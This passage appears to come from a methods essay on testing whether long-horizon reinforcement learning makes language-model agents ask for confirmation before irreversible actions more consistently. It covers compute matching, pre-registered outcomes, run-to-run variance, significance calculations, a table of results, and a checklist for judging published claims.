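Each run takes 320,000 steps in the environment, as 80,000 short episodes or 20,000 long ones. At 500 tokens per step, each run also trains on 160 million tokens. Once these two quantities are equal, others can't be:

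- Short RL gets 80,000 final rewards and long RL gets 20,000.
- The starting model completes 81% of short episodes (0.95⁴) and 44% of long ones (0.95¹⁶). Short imitation therefore has about 65,000 successes to learn from and long imitation about 8,800. To reach 160 million tokens, the group goes through the first set about 1.2 times and the second about 2.3 times.
- The scaffold sends the model the whole history at every step. The model reads an average of 1,250 tokens per step in a short episode and 4,250 in a long one, so the long arms need more compute.

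If compute were proportional to tokens read and both RL arms got the compute of short RL, long RL would have fewer than 6,000 episodes. The difference in compute is large in real studies too. Dang and colleagues' single-stage training on terminal recordings took 21.65 hours with recordings cut off at 8,000 tokens and 50.81 hours at 16,000.

The group decides to equalize environment steps and training tokens, and to report compute. If it can do more runs, it will repeat the two RL arms at equal compute.

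The success rates also determine how much each RL arm can learn at first. With eight attempts per task, 81% of the short groups and 99% of the long ones contain both a success and a failure, so most groups in both arms are informative from the start.

### Outcomes fixed in advance

Before training, the group writes down three outcomes, all measured on the final checkpoint of each run:

1. Agreement across repeated runs is κ, the chance-corrected measure, applied to the choice to ask for confirmation.
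2. Consistency across unrelated situations is the main outcome. Each of 300 test sets contains two unlike tasks, such as deleting records and sending a payment, each in an irreversible and a reversible version. The score is the share of sets in which the model asks before both irreversible steps and before neither reversible one. A model that asks at random half the time scores 6%, and one that always asks scores 0.
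3. Capability is the success rate on separate office tasks that don't call for confirmation.

The group runs every test set ten times, so each consistency score comes from 3,000 trials. None of the test situations appears in training.

Choosing the outcome measure after seeing the results would let the group pick whichever one favored its theory. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on RL for language models, compares several ways of stabilizing RL. One method had the highest held-out accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. A researcher who chose the measure afterwards could have called either method the best.

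A target set in advance also makes it harder to present a partial success as a full one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and then used RLVR to repair some defects. They registered their targets before the RLVR stage. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%, while it stayed flat in a control with random rewards. Obedience to an instruction to think in English rose by 9.1 percentage points, and they reported that this fell short of the registered target.

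### Why the training run is the unit of analysis

The study compares training methods, so its sample size is the number of training runs. Repeating the same method with another seed may produce a model that scores differently. Testing one model on more prompts gives a better estimate of that model's score but doesn't show how much the next run would differ.

Suppose scores vary between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 0.04. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

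0.04 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.033

Randomness in the model's responses adds to this. With 300 test trials per model, the standard error is about 0.040. With 3,000 trials it is 0.033, and with 30,000 it is still 0.033. Doubling the training runs to six per arm, with 3,000 trials each, lowers it to 0.024.

With three runs per arm, the test has four degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 2.78. The observed difference must therefore exceed 2.78 × 0.033, or about 0.09, to be significant. If the true difference were 0.09, the study would detect it only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.12 for an 80% chance of detection.

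Verma gives a formula for the number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of detection:

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. With the book's σ of about 0.05, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. For σ = 0.04 and Δ = 0.09 it gives about three per arm, but allowing for the uncertainty in σ raises that to five.

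#### How much training runs really vary

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times with SFT, changing only the seed. The accuracy scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and the result overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

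Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained the same network 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks. They then compared pairs of single runs. Although the method was identical, a significance test on the test items found a difference in 11% to 34% of cases, depending on the task. A test that treated each training run as one observation, with 25 runs on each side, wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, as expected.

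Comparing only a few runs can still suggest a difference that doesn't exist. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two sets of five runs on a simulated running task and got a p-value of 0.031, even though the two algorithms were in fact equally good.

Other studies found much less variation. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), accuracy after RL on programming tasks had a standard deviation across three seeds of at most about 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. Three runs can be enough when the variation is that small. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods, with three seeds each. The two methods differed by 4.2 to 5.0 points in the share of tasks solved, and the p-values on four measures were between 0.003 and 0.008.

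Variation in accuracy is a poor predictor of variation in behavior. In the three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long, but the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, did. A planned value such as 0.04 is therefore a guess until the group has measured its own consistency score over several runs.

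### The results

| Arm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean across situations | Mean κ | Mean capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | – | – | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Short imitation | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Long imitation | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Short RL | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Long RL | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

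The columns for single runs show the main outcome, consistency across situations. A group with only one run per arm might have compared 0.54 for short RL with 0.58 for long RL and found a gain of only 4 points. With different seeds, it might have compared 0.48 with 0.67 and reported a gain of 19 points.

The standard deviation within arms, pooled over all four, is 0.04. Pooling leaves eight degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.31. The three effects on the main outcome are:

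| Effect | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | (0.51 + 0.63)/2 − (0.45 + 0.47)/2 | 0.11 | 0.023 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Horizon | (0.47 + 0.63)/2 − (0.45 + 0.51)/2 | 0.07 | 0.023 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Interaction | (0.63 − 0.51) − (0.47 − 0.45) | 0.10 | 0.046 | −0.01 to 0.21 |

The first two effects each compare six runs with six others. The interaction is harder to estimate, as it was with the crossed scaffolds, and its standard error is twice as large as theirs.

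RL raised consistency more than imitation did. The horizon effect of 0.07 is harder to interpret because it averages 0.12 under RL and 0.02 under imitation. Long episodes may matter mainly under RL, but the interval for the interaction includes zero. It would take six runs per arm, or 24 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.10.

Pooling also assumes that runs vary equally in every arm, which may be false. When *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same RL to two differently prepared starting points, with three seeds each, the standard deviations in overall accuracy were 0.19 and 1.08 points. Welch's t-test, which Colas and colleagues recommend for comparing different algorithms, doesn't assume equal variances. Applied to the two RL arms alone, it gives a difference of 0.12 with an interval from 0.03 to 0.21.

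κ shows a different pattern. It is about 0.16 higher in the RL arms than in the imitation arms, but hardly changes with episode length. RL may simply have narrowed the model's output, which the group can check by sampling the starting checkpoint at lower temperatures.

Long RL also produced more capable models than short RL, 0.70 compared with 0.62. To test whether this could explain the difference in consistency, the group examined checkpoints saved when the long RL runs had reached a capability of 0.62. Their mean consistency across situations was 0.59, still 0.08 above short RL. With the same variation between runs, the interval around that difference is −0.01 to 0.17. The earlier checkpoints also had less training, and the capability test may miss some of the skills that long episodes teach.

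The group can report that RL made this model more consistent across situations than imitation did, and that longer episodes increased the effect of RL. It doesn't yet know whether longer episodes help only under RL, or how much of their effect comes from greater capability.

### Other patterns the study could have found

Itzhak and colleagues stated beforehand which pattern of results would point to pretraining and which to the instruction data. The group does the same for its four arms, measuring each rise from the starting checkpoint:

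| Pattern | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All four arms rise together | Practice on the tasks or familiarity with the scaffold raised consistency, whatever the training method or horizon | Test in a scaffold that is new to every arm |
| Both RL arms rise equally | RL matters, but there is no sign that a longer horizon does | Whether narrower output explains the rise |
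| Both long arms rise equally | Something in long tasks matters, and imitation is enough to teach it | Whether long episodes contain more checking and error correction |
| Only long RL rises | The result fits the claim about long-horizon RL | The interval for the interaction, capability, and a second base model |
| Long RL rises, but the gain vanishes at equal capability | Longer training probably raised consistency by raising skill, so the total effect remains but there is little sign of a direct one | Whether the capability test uses different tasks from the consistency test |
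| The gain appears across repeated runs but not across situations | The model repeats its choices more reliably within each situation, without applying them more widely | The starting checkpoint at lower temperatures |

The last two patterns can occur together with any of the others. If no arm rises, the group should also report the interval, because with three runs per arm, a measured difference of zero between two arms is compatible with a true difference of up to 0.09 in either direction.

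### A version that needs only released checkpoints

Someone who can't train models can compare published checkpoints from immediately before and after an RL stage. Olmo 3 and one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek models have such pairs for RL on single responses. The SkillRL and Agent-STAR checkpoints that Liu and Qian used provide pairs for RL on multi-step tasks.

The tester runs the same 300 test sets on both checkpoints of each pair, in the same scaffold and at several temperatures, and calculates the change in consistency. Each pair counts as one observation because it normally comes from one RL run. If the standard deviation between runs were known to be 0.04, a single pair's consistency would have to change by about 0.08 to stand out from that variation. For most released models, nobody outside the developer knows this standard deviation, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out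 that applying their figure to other model families is an assumption.

Several pairs give better evidence than one. In a coin-toss test like the one for the Olmo 3 items, five independent pairs that all show a rise give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. Six pairs from one developer would be weaker evidence because they wouldn't be fully independent.

A rise in consistency often comes with a large rise in capability. *T1* (2026) followed one model through training for long terminal tasks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 43.8 at the start to 49.4 after SFT and 64.0 after RL.

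This version can support the claim that consistency usually rises during the RL stages developers have released. It can't isolate the effect of horizon, and without an imitation arm it can't show that RL was needed.

### Eight questions for judging a published claim

1. Does the comparison vary what the claim names as the cause, such as the horizon and not just the presence of RL?
2. Did the models start from the same checkpoint?
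3. How many training runs does each arm have, and do the error bars reflect variation between them? It's worth checking this for every result in a paper. Nie and colleagues trained their smallest model on four-step workflows with five seeds, but their result on transfer to longer workflows comes from one of those models.
4. Does the test include unrelated situations, with control versions in which the model should behave differently?
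5. Did the researchers choose the main outcome, the checkpoint and the amount of training before they saw the results?
6. Did every model get the same prompts, scaffold and response limit, and how many of its runs were unreadable or cut off?
7. Did the control arm itself change? *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained 104 controls on the same prompts as its misaligned models but with harmless completions. On average they barely changed, with a shift of −0.023, but one control shifted by 0.275 and no other by more than 0.090. For that model, training on code in general may explain part of what looked like an effect of insecure code.
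8. Does the paper report capability separately, and if it adjusts for capability, does it say whether it is claiming a total or a direct effect?
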